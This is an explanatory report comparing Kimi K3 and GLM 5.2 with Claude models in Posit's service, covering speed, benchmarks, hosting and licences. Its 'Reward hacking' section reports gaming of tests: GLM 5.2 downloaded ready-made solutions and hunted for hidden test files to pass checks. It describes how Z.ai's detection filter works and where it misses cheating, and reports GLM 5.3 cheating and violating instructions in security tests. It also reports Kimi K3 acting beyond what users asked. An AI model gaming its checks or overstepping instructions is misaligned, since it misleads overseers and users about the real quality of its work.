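In December 2026, Posit's documentation still stated that "the GLM models and Kimi K3" stream almost twice as many tokens per second as Anthropic's models, and recommended Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 for agentic coding, "where their speed shows most". By then Posit no longer listed GLM 5.2, and Anthropic had moved on to its 5.5 generation. The claim probably still holds for GLM 5.3 if it runs on the same servers, since SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* says it has the same base model as GLM 5.2. But Posit has not published new tests of the GLM models it now offers or of the newer Claude models.

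The real gap could be wider than Posit claimed because the models use different tokenizers. If the Claude 5 models need 35% more tokens for the same text, as Couch estimated, each of their tokens carries less text. If Sonnet 5 streamed 60 tokens per second and Kimi K3 streamed 120, Sonnet's 60 tokens would contain as much text as about 44 of Kimi K3's (60 / 1.35), so Kimi K3 would deliver about 2.7 times as much text per second.

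That is an upper limit, because Couch wrote "almost" twice and his 35% may be too high. The adjustment also doesn't apply to Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which use older tokenizers. Without knowing which Claude models Posit tested, we can only place the speed ratio measured in text between a little under 2 and 2.7.

### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis' measurements support Posit's claim fairly well when Baseten is the host. Artificial Analysis sends each service a prompt of about 10,000 tokens and reports the median speed over the previous 72 hours. The Claude figures come from its *Claude Opus 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, *Claude Opus 5 (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) Benchmarks y análisis de proveedores*. "Xhigh" is the effort setting between "high" and "max".

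| Model and provider | Tokens per second | Seconds for a 500-token answer, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (max), Inco's fast service | 540 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 (max), Fireworks | 115 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 (max), Baseten | 96 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 (max), Moonshot AI | 38 | 70 |
| GLM 5.2 (max), Baseten's fast service | 249 | 11 |
| GLM 5.2 (max), Baseten | 128 | 22 |
| GLM 5.2 (max), Z.ai | 82 | 35 |
| GLM 5.2 (max), DeepInfra | 62 | 41 |
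| Claude Sonnet 5 (high), Anthropic | 66 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max), Anthropic | 58 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh), Anthropic | 54 | 41 |

On Baseten's standard service, GLM 5.2 was 2.2 times as fast as Opus 5 at maximum effort and 1.9 times as fast as Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 was 1.7 times as fast as Opus 5 and 1.5 times as fast as Sonnet 5. The average of the four ratios is 1.8, so "almost twice" is a fair summary of the pair, though generous to Kimi K3. (The 35% adjustment would raise these ratios only if Artificial Analysis counts each model's tokens with that model's own tokenizer.)

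Artificial Analysis took these measurements weeks apart and on Baseten's public services, which may not perform exactly like the servers that handle Posit's requests. Still, the numbers from the summer are similar. Opus 5 ran at 52.8 tokens per second at launch, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Baseten reported an average of around 100 tokens per second for its first GLM 5.2 service.

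The choice of host affects speed more than the choice between the Chinese models and Claude. On Moonshot's service, Kimi K3 was slower than any Claude model in the table. It was about fourteen times as fast on Inco's service as on Moonshot's. If Posit had bought Kimi K3 from Moonshot, its maker, it would have had to report that the model was slower than Claude.

Claude's effort setting barely affects its streaming speed but greatly affects the wait before an answer begins. Opus 5 took about 55 seconds to begin its answer at maximum effort and 31 seconds one level down. At high effort, Sonnet 5 completed a 500-token answer slightly sooner than Kimi K3 on Baseten, although it streamed more slowly. That comparison is rough because, judging by the published times, Artificial Analysis seems to have used a standard assumption of about 2,000 reasoning tokens for both Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 rather than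 counting what each model wrote.

Streaming speed can be a poor guide to how long a whole task takes. In the earlier test at maximum effort, Nebius, another host, streamed only 16% faster than Baseten. But when Artificial Analysis later tested Kimi K3 at low effort, an Intelligence Index task took 3.4 minutes on Nebius and 6.9 minutes on Baseten.

### Why the same model runs at different speeds

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. For every token, the chips have to read the weights they need from memory. With a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the speed depends mainly on how much data the chips must read and how fast they can read it.

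Both Chinese models reduce the reading by using a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of the 896 experts in each of these layers, and GLM 5.2 uses 8 of 256. For any one token, 104 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, or just under 4%, according to Moonshot AI's technical report. GLM 5.2 has 40 billion active parameters out of 753 billion. Z.ai gives a total of 744 billion for the GLM-5 family, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. The extra 9 billion parameters are probably in an additional layer, included with the model, that predicts upcoming tokens.

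If Kimi K3 used every parameter for each token, the chips would have to read at least 1.4 terabytes per token, even with the weights stored in 4 bits. An Nvidia B200, which hosts commonly use for these models, reads roughly 8 terabytes per second, so one chip would generate fewer than six tokens per second. Hosts spread the model over many chips that read in parallel, but the chips then have to exchange results for each layer, which takes time. Experts that a token doesn't use still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need them.

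Storing weights in fewer bits also reduces the amount of data read from memory. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with most of its weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. InfoQ (2025) reports that the same approach made an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, generate text about twice as fast.

When only one person is using Kimi K3, the gain is smaller than one might expect because Moonshot AI left the attention layers and the two experts that every token passes through in 16 bits. The dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imply that the 16 selected experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. Those take up 24 gigabytes in 4 bits, and the other 55 billion take up about 110 gigabytes in 16 bits. Each token therefore requires reading about 135 gigabytes, compared with 208 if everything were in 16 bits.

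Z.ai published GLM 5.2 in 16 bits, and hosts compress it themselves. Its 40 billion active parameters take up 80 gigabytes uncompressed and would take up 20 if a host compressed all of them to 4 bits. Compression can make a model less accurate, so Artificial Analysis also compares each host's answers with those of a reference version. For GLM 5.2, DeepInfra's 4-bit service reached 73% of the reference score, Nebius's 4-bit service reached 100%, and Baseten's standard service reached 93%. For Kimi K3, which already comes in 4 bits, the hosts' scores ranged from 93% to 102% of the reference.

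GLM 5.2 can also use speculative decoding to produce several tokens from one reading of its weights. An additional layer predicts the next few tokens, then the full model checks them all at once and keeps the ones that pass. Z.ai reports that improvements to the layer increased the average number of tokens accepted at a time from 4.56 to 5.47. Kimi K3 comes without such a layer, so a host needs a separate prediction model to get the same benefit.

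### Batching and spare capacity

Reading all these weights for one customer at a time is too expensive, so a host groups requests into a batch, reads the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch. Each customer gets tokens a little more slowly, but the chips produce far more tokens in total.

Li and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, measured this for a single expert layer of Kimi K3 on 32 chips. With 2 tokens per chip, the layer took 128 microseconds. With 128 tokens per chip, it took 240. The chips did 64 times as much work in less than twice the time. If all 92 of Kimi K3's expert layers took that long, each customer would get at most about 85 tokens per second with the small batch and 45 with the large one, but total output would be 34 times as high. (The test used artificial data and left out attention, which would slow both cases.)

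The 4-bit format also helps most with large batches. Tokens from different customers use different experts, so a large enough batch uses nearly all of them. Together the experts hold about 2.7 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and 5.4 terabytes at 16.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives the cost of using smaller batches to serve each user faster. At 53 tokens per second per user, a B200 processed 5,834 tokens per second in total, at 8.2 cents per million tokens. At 98 tokens per second per user, it processed 2,754 tokens per second in total, at 17 cents per million. An "almost twice as fast" service therefore costs the host about twice as much per token with the same chip and model.

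Some companies offer customers this choice. Baseten's *How we built the new fastest API for GLM-5.2* describes a fast service that runs on the same B200 chips as the standard one. For the fast service, Baseten greatly reduced the maximum batch size and changed how it divides work between chips. It charges 50% more per token for this service, which in autumn was about twice as fast as the standard one.

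Anthropic also sells Opus 5 in a fast mode. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* says this mode is about 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, at $10 for input and $50 for output. That would be about 145 tokens per second, faster than either Chinese model on Baseten's standard service. Posit's price list in August included only the standard rates for Opus 5, so the speed gap Posit reported was between Anthropic's standard service and Baseten's. A customer who paid for fast mode could have reversed that gap.

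Speed also depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* measured five times as much total output per chip on Nvidia's GB300 system as on AMD's MI355X when each user got 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives no result for the AMD chip at 75 tokens per second or more. Service can be slow even on good chips. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 chips as an example for its customers. With 32 requests at once, each user got fewer than 10 tokens per second.

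Speed also depends on how many other people are using the service. Baseten advertised 601 tokens per second for GLM 5.2, based on an Artificial Analysis measurement from a Saturday evening in July, when business traffic was probably light. By autumn, the median for its fast service was around 250. Baseten says performance varies substantially with traffic and with the length of prompts and answers. In a single test in early August, when Kimi K3 had been on outside servers for two weeks, Posit could easily have measured a different ratio than in a test a month later.

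### The context cap

Capacity is also why Posit AI limits Kimi K3 to 250,000 tokens. Posit set a similar limit of 256,000 for GLM 5.2. Both models support a million tokens, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 kept their full million. The difference in how much text fits is smaller than the limits suggest, because the Claude 5 models split the same text into more tokens. If Couch's 35% figure is right, 250,000 Kimi K3 tokens hold as much text as about 340,000 Claude 5 tokens.

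Long conversations use memory that a host could give to other customers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an ordinary language model, the stored results that the model consults for each new token grow in proportion to the length of the text. Kimi K3 avoids much of this growth because 69 of its 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size, and only the other 24 store something for every token. Moonshot AI claims that this design generates text up to 6.3 times faster in conversations of a million tokens, a length that Posit's subscribers can't reach.

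Each of the remaining 24 layers still stores about 512 numbers per token, according to the model's published configuration. At two bytes per number, a conversation of a million tokens takes up roughly 25 gigabytes and one of 250,000 about 6, so the same memory can hold four times as many conversations at the lower limit. Among other hosts, Baseten's public service offered Kimi K3 with the full million tokens in autumn, while Databricks limited it to 205,000.

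Most subscribers will never notice the cap, since even the session in the worked example ended at 100,000 tokens. It affects people who work with very large codebases or keep one conversation going for days. These heavy users also gain the most from a cheaper model.

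## How good the models were, and where they were rougher

Kimi K3 saved subscribers a lot of money if it could replace Opus 5, but little or nothing if it was only as good as Sonnet 5. Posit ranked it above Opus 5, but independent tests from the summer support a slightly lower ranking, above the older Opus 4.8 but below Opus 5 on long office assignments. GLM 5.2's coding results nearly match Posit's description, except on very long jobs and jobs that need many different tools.

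### Posit's impressions

Posit, which sells both models, placed Kimi K3 between Opus 5 and Fable 5, and GLM 5.2 near Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5 for coding, based on how the models "feel". It published no tasks or scores to support these comparisons and did not say how many people had tried the models.

Four days later, Posit published a chart in its AI newsletter comparing the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on qualities such as coding, vision and communication style, and called it "entirely vibes-based". The chart left out the Chinese models, but the newsletter repeated the judgement on Kimi K3, which is also based on impressions.

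Posit had a reason to trust its impressions over benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks. Posit argued that models trained this way do well on tricky problems they can solve alone, but can fail on real requests, which are often ambiguous. For example, an analyst who types "clean up this data" has not said which odd values are errors, so the model has to guess or ask.

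There is some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best proprietary models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with secret questions. Tuning to the public tests would produce that difference, though the secret tests may also measure skills at which open-weight models are weaker.

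Posit considered Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 exceptions. It found both "exceptionally well-rounded and intuitive" and said some newer open-weight models respond to prompts about as well as proprietary ones. No public benchmark tests Posit Assistant, and people who analyze data all day are well placed to notice how well a model responds. But they can't tell two models of similar quality apart by impression alone, and Posit placed Kimi K3 between Anthropic's two best models, which are themselves close.

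A single ranking also hides differences between skills. Posit's example is GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model that is about as good as Sonnet 5 at agentic coding but worse at reading plots. For data science, Posit suggested averaging a model's coding and vision scores. This counts heavily against GLM 5.2, which can't see plots. GLM 5.2 can still look for problems in the data by computing averages and printing tables, but it has to think of the right check, whereas a model with vision might notice the problem in a plot.

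### Spotting faults in plots

Posit published a score for Kimi K3 on only one skill, reading plots. In 2025 its developers noticed that when models made a plot with a surprising trend, the models often described the expected trend instead of the one shown. Posit built a test, bluffbench, to measure this. In the hardest version, the testers secretly altered well-known datasets so that the plots contradicted what a model had learned about them.

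The leading models of 2025 got about a tenth of these right, although they read most plots correctly when the columns had neutral names. Posit let them take private notes and reason for longer, which barely helped. When Posit wrote the correct interpretation into the start of a model's answer, the model then contradicted it.

Newer models solved most of the problem. Posit (2026) reported in its June newsletter that Fable 5 scored about 73% on the hardest version. Gemma 4 had set a record of 39% in March, which may be partly why Posit chose it over Qwen 3.5 in May.

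Posit then needed a harder test, so it introduced bluffbench2 in July (Posit, 2026). The test imitates an ordinary session with a coding agent that can run R code. The agent loads some data and makes a few plots and tables unrelated to the test. Then the user asks for a plot, which contains a subtle fault of a kind found in real data, such as a stuck sensor, two swapped columns or mixed units.

In Posit's example, a scatterplot of patient data looks normal except for a few points that lie exactly on a straight line, because one study site had filled in missing cholesterol values with estimates. An analyst who noticed this would mark those values as missing before going further.

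The agent gets a full point if it mentions the fault without being asked. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the agent gets half a point if it mentions the fault then and nothing if it doesn't.

Kimi K3 scored 13.46%, behind Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which tied for first at 16.35%. These percentages match 7 and 8.5 points out of 52, so if the test had 52 plots, Kimi K3 was 1.5 points behind. With so few plots, the gap could easily be due to chance. Posit also ran Kimi K3 at its middle effort setting, so the model might have done better at the highest.

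Kimi K3 therefore did about as well as the leading models on this task, though the leaders did poorly. They found between a sixth of the faults, if they earned only full points, and a third, if they earned only half points. The August newsletter included no scores for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, the two models that matter most for the price comparison.

Posit warned against concluding that models read plots badly in general. The faults were very subtle, and when Posit made them slightly more obvious, models reported them consistently. In an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, the suspicious points were a little denser, and Opus 4.8 found them reliably. Posit inferred that the models were missing the subtle faults rather than detecting them and leaving them out of their answers. It expects an attentive analyst to excel at the test but did not publish a human score.

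The agents also sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, which made them much less likely to notice the fault. Users can reduce this risk by asking for the raw data first.

These results are one reason Posit Assistant runs only a little code at a time during open-ended analysis and then reports what it found. Kimi K3 spots faults nearly as well as Fable 5, but subscribers have to look at the plots themselves with either model.

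The software around a model can also affect its score. On the original bluffbench, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher inside Posit Assistant than in a minimal setup, while Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both. A model's score in another company's tool is therefore only a rough guide to how it will behave in Posit's.

### Independent results for Kimi K3

At its release in July, Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's newest Opus model, had 56. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that Kimi K3 also came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building web interfaces. He expected it to be the closest an open-weight model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1 in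 early 2025.

Kimi K3 also did well on office work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the model ranked above Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, which tests realistic professional tasks, and second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, the test with thousands of files. But Opus 5, released a week after Kimi K3, beat it on AA-Briefcase even at a reduced effort setting, which is the clearest evidence against Posit's decision to place Kimi K3 above Opus 5.

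Kimi K3 was also slow on those assignments, averaging 56.4 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This was partly because Moonshot's servers were slow, but the model also wrote nearly three times as many tokens per task as Kimi K2.6 and took about 50% more turns. Some of its improvement probably came from working longer.

Moonshot AI's own results are more favorable to Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), they cover 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

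Such counts need caution. According to the footnotes, Moonshot AI often ran Kimi K3 in its own coding agent, Kimi Code, and other models in different agents. On one long coding test, Fable 5's safety filters interrupted 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered the model's score. (When those filters detect a sensitive subject, such as cybersecurity, Anthropic passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.) For the coding test DeepSWE, Moonshot also reported Kimi K3's official leaderboard score of 67.3, which came from a simple agent that Moonshot did not build.

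### Independent results for GLM 5.2

GLM 5.2 scored 51 in June on the same version of the Intelligence Index as Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models at the time, seven points ahead of the next model. It was five points behind Opus 4.8.

The index covers much more than coding, which is all that Posit praised GLM 5.2 for. On coding, its results were closer to Claude's:

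| Test | GLM 5.2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena WebDev (people choose between two web pages) | 1,593 | Fable 5: 1,654 |
| PostTrainBench (the agent trains small models) | 34.3% | Opus 4.8: 34.1%; Fable 5: 30.7% |
| AA-Briefcase (office documents, for comparison) | 1,266 | Opus 4.8: 1,356; Fable 5: 1,587 |

These figures come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Code Arena and AA-Briefcase use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual scale, people would prefer Fable 5's web page to GLM 5.2's about 59% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 would win about 86% of comparisons.

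GLM 5.2 ranked above every Claude Opus 4 model on Code Arena, including Opus 4.6, one of the two models Posit had compared it with. Willison was surprised that it could design web pages so well without being able to see them. In his own informal test, he asks models to draw animals by writing code. GLM 5.2 drew an excellent animated pelican on a bicycle, but its opossum on a scooter was hardly recognizable and much worse than its predecessor's.

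Artificial Analysis measured GLM 5.2 at 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands. Z.ai, the model's developer, reported 81%, so it does not seem to have exaggerated much.

GLM 5.2 was weaker on the longest jobs. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports Z.ai's (Zhipu AI's) own results. On FrontierSWE, whose projects take hours to dozens of hours, GLM 5.2 scored 74.4%, one point below Opus 4.8. On SWE-Marathon, which includes tasks like building a compiler, it scored only half as much as Opus 4.8.

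GLM 5.2 also had trouble with work that involves many different tools. The Decoder reports that it was well behind Opus 4.8 on the Tool-Decathlon test, though nearly level with it on MCP-Atlas, another tool test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper about another open-weight model, includes results from a later version of Tool-Decathlon. GLM 5.2 scored below that model, which scored slightly below Sonnet 5.

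Posit's judgement of GLM 5.2 therefore holds up fairly well for ordinary coding. The model comes close to the Claude models Posit named when writing and testing an R package, but probably not when given a very long task or connected to a dozen other services.

### Where Kimi K3 was rougher

Posit did not say what was rough about Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI listed three limitations when it launched the model.

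Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on conversations that include all of its earlier reasoning. If the software around it doesn't send that reasoning back, or a user switches to Kimi K3 partway through a conversation with another model, the quality of its answers "may become highly unstable". Moonshot advises against switching mid-session.

Posit Assistant lets users switch models during a conversation, so someone might begin an analysis with Opus 5, notice how fast their credit is going and change to Kimi K3. Posit did not warn against this in its announcement, or say whether Posit Assistant sends Kimi K3's reasoning back to the model. Until Posit says more, starting a new conversation is safer.

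Moonshot also warned that Kimi K3 can be too proactive. It trained the model mainly for long, difficult tasks, so when a request is unclear or a small problem comes up, Kimi K3 may make a decision the user did not expect. In data analysis, that could mean dropping incomplete rows when the analyst only wanted to count them. Moonshot recommends setting explicit limits in the model's standing instructions. The company admitted that Kimi K3 was noticeably less pleasant to use than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

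On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability in real work. Later data from real users partly confirmed this. Agent Arena, a ranking run by the company Arena, estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average one. It bases these estimates on signs of success and failure in people's sessions with agents, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands.

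*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article from early November, reports that Kimi K3 was 0.9% better than average overall and 1.3% better on praise versus complaints, but 4.5% worse at running shell commands reliably. Shell commands are the typed instructions that coding agents use to move files, install packages and start programs. Users seem to have been fairly content with Kimi K3, even though it made more errors with its tools than most models. The average probably included stronger models by November than were available in August, so Kimi K3 may have compared better when Posit tested it.

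### Wrong answers and missing ones

Kimi K3 was also more prone to making up answers than GLM 5.2. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, and declining to answer loses none. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. This rate rose from 39% for Kimi K2.6 to 51% for Kimi K3, while GLM 5.2's was 28.1% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

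The rate makes Kimi K3 look worse than it was, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to decline. Converted to numbers per 100 questions, the published rates give:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 25 | 21 | 54 |

Kimi K3 gave thirteen more correct answers than its predecessor and only about two more wrong ones. But when it didn't have the correct answer, it was about as likely to give a wrong one as to decline to answer. GLM 5.2 gave far fewer correct answers than Kimi K3, but it declined more often when it didn't have one.

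For an analyst, this matters most when a model answers from memory, for example about what a function's argument does or which test suits a small sample. If the model gets a function wrong, the code will often fail with an error. Bad statistical advice is more dangerous because code based on it can run without errors.

### Reward hacking in GLM 5.2

Z.ai trained GLM 5.2 for coding partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, an automatic test passes or fails each attempt, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely. A trick that produces the same result as a good solution also passes the test. When a model learns such a trick, researchers call it reward hacking.

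GLM 5.2 did this more often than GLM 5.1, according to Z.ai. The Decoder reports that the model downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden test files. Sometimes it combined several commands to find the hidden test cases and feed them into its solution. These attempts earned full marks without teaching the model anything about programming.

Z.ai responded with a two-stage check. A set of rules first flags suspicious actions, such as certain downloads. A separate language model then judges whether the flagged action was an attempt to cheat. If it was, the system blocks the action and returns dummy data, but lets the model being trained continue the task. Z.ai chose this over stopping the task because abandoning too many tasks can destabilize training.

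This removes the reward for cheating that the rules can catch. If the rules miss a trick, it never reaches the judge, and the model still gets the reward. Z.ai's account shows that the company recognized the problem during training, but not how often the finished GLM 5.2 cheats.

The next model, GLM 5.3, gives some reason for doubt. Z.ai made it entirely by further training GLM 5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model cheated to reach some of its correct answers and violated instructions when the security company Irregular tested it. Those tests measured hacking skill, which is very different from data analysis, but Posit now recommends GLM 5.3 for coding in place of GLM 5.2.

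The Decoder called Z.ai's disclosure unusually candid. A company that didn't disclose the same problem would look better than Z.ai. A programmer who asks an agent to make a failing test pass should check whether the agent fixed the program or changed the test.

### The gap in late 2026

By December, Kimi K3 was no longer the best open-weight model. Moonshot had trained it further and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far it was behind the best proprietary models on 3 December.

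Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version, so a score from July can't be compared with one from December. For each open-weight model, he found the first public proprietary model that had reached the same score and counted the days since its release.

Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro started about a month closer to the frontier.

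Customers who don't download weights had a shorter wait. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind. By this measure, a company that wanted open weights but refused Chinese models would have been using technology about three months older than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

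Other estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put GLM 5.2 level with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index in June, a lag of 3.4 months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, with a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All of these estimates are shorter than the 8 to 10 months found on secret benchmarks in the spring, and they are too favorable to open-weight models if those benchmarks are the better guide to unfamiliar work.

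A model's position on the Intelligence Index can also change quickly. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top proprietary models. The gap may have widened because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in between, but a change in the index itself could also have contributed.

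Moonshot also seems to have fixed some of Kimi K3's weaknesses in Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports particularly large improvements in work that involves repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. In Moonshot's own test with questions designed to provoke false statements, the share of false statements fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On Agent Arena, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from below average to 7.9% above average at running shell commands and 7.7% above average on the balance of praise against complaints.

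Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked lower with real users than its best benchmark results suggest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot measured 65.7% for the model, less than a point behind Opus 5.5, and Artificial Analysis measured 67%, the highest it had recorded for any model at the time. On Agent Arena, which drew on more than 17,500 real sessions with Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was the best open-weight model but came 13th overall.

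## Who may run the models: open weights, licences and hosting

Posit buys access to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 from Baseten, an American host, rather than from the Chinese companies that made them. There are two other ways to use a Chinese open-weight model.

One way to use the models is to buy access directly from their makers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which then receive the customer's prompts. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

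The other option is to run the weights on hardware the customer controls. In the forum thread *Positron Enterprise Coding Assistant*, a Posit employee described helping security-conscious customers do this with Google's much smaller Gemma 4, so that no data left their servers.

### From RStudio to Baseten and back

When a subscriber selects Kimi K3 in RStudio and asks for a plot, the request, which can include the contents of relevant files, seems to go to Posit first. Posit tells companies with firewalls to unblock three fixed internet addresses for the service to work, and it has to count tokens somewhere to deduct credit. If customers connect their own account with a model provider, their requests go straight from their software to the provider, according to Posit's *Privacy & terms*.

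Posit passes the subscriber's request to Baseten, which describes how it handles requests in *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. A program called the frontend puts the request into the model's input format and cuts it into tokens. Each copy of the model runs on eight Nvidia GB300 chips, so a rack of 72 holds nine copies, and Baseten has several racks in different places. A router looks for a copy that can reach the cache, which stores computation for the earlier part of the conversation. A request that goes to a copy without access to that stored computation misses the cache, which may be why Posit could not promise subscribers a cache hit after any particular delay.

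After the model responds, the frontend separates the model's reasoning from its answer, extracts any instruction to run code and returns the parsed response to Posit Assistant. The code runs in the subscriber's own R session, not on Baseten's servers.

### Where the servers are

Baseten is a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco, according to its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), but its servers can be elsewhere. Its standard service uses one shared web address, and Baseten can change which regions handle the requests sent there. Customers who need their requests to stay in a particular region must ask Baseten to restrict them.

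Baseten's *Model APIs* advertises a platform spread across more than 20 clouds, with the option of processing inside the United States. Its *Trust Center* lists Amazon and Google as computing suppliers, both with the location "Global". Baseten added two more, Datasection and Buzz HPC, in October and November 2026. The list may be incomplete, because Baseten's contract lets it leave out infrastructure companies that have no access to customers' personal data.

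Posit describes the hardware only as "GPU infrastructure that does not retain data" and does not name a country. Its price is weak evidence that it does not restrict requests to American data centers. Vercel resells Kimi K3 from several hosts, including Baseten, and Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* puts the surcharge for keeping requests in American data centers at about 10%. Posit's August price was exactly Moonshot's price plus Posit's own 10%, with no surcharge on top. But Baseten may not charge Posit extra for the restriction, so subscribers who need to know the country would have to ask Posit.

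### Two different licences

Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Codersera's *Kimi K2.7 vs GLM 5.2* (2026). This common free-software licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Baseten can therefore sell GLM 5.2 without asking or paying Z.ai.

Moonshot also started from the MIT licence but has moved away from it. In July 2025, its licence for Kimi K2 added to the MIT text a requirement that companies display the name "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot no longer calls the Kimi K3 licence a modified MIT licence and now requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement.

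The new requirement applies to companies that run what Moonshot AI calls a "Model as a Service" business. Such a business gives outsiders access to a language model and lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside specific features or a harness, as well as the "mere relaying" of requests to models that others host.

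A company that runs a Model as a Service business must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 for any commercial purpose if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

The $20 million is the group's total revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and the Model as a Service business doesn't have to involve Kimi K3. On a literal reading of the licence, a large cloud company that sells access only to other models would still need Moonshot's agreement before putting Kimi K3 into its own commercial products.

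Moonshot kept the branding rule, with "Kimi K3" as the name to display. The threshold is $20 million a month in revenue from a single product, twelve times the threshold for the agreement. Neither the branding rule nor the agreement rule applies to internal use, or to anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner".

### Who needs Moonshot's agreement

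A university that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff does not need an agreement because it isn't selling access to a model, even though its total revenue probably exceeds $20 million. The exemption for internal use ends as soon as the model's outputs become available to third parties. Publishing a paper that contains text from Kimi K3 might end it, and it is unclear from the licence whether students are third parties. Losing the exemption would not affect a university with no Model as a Service business.

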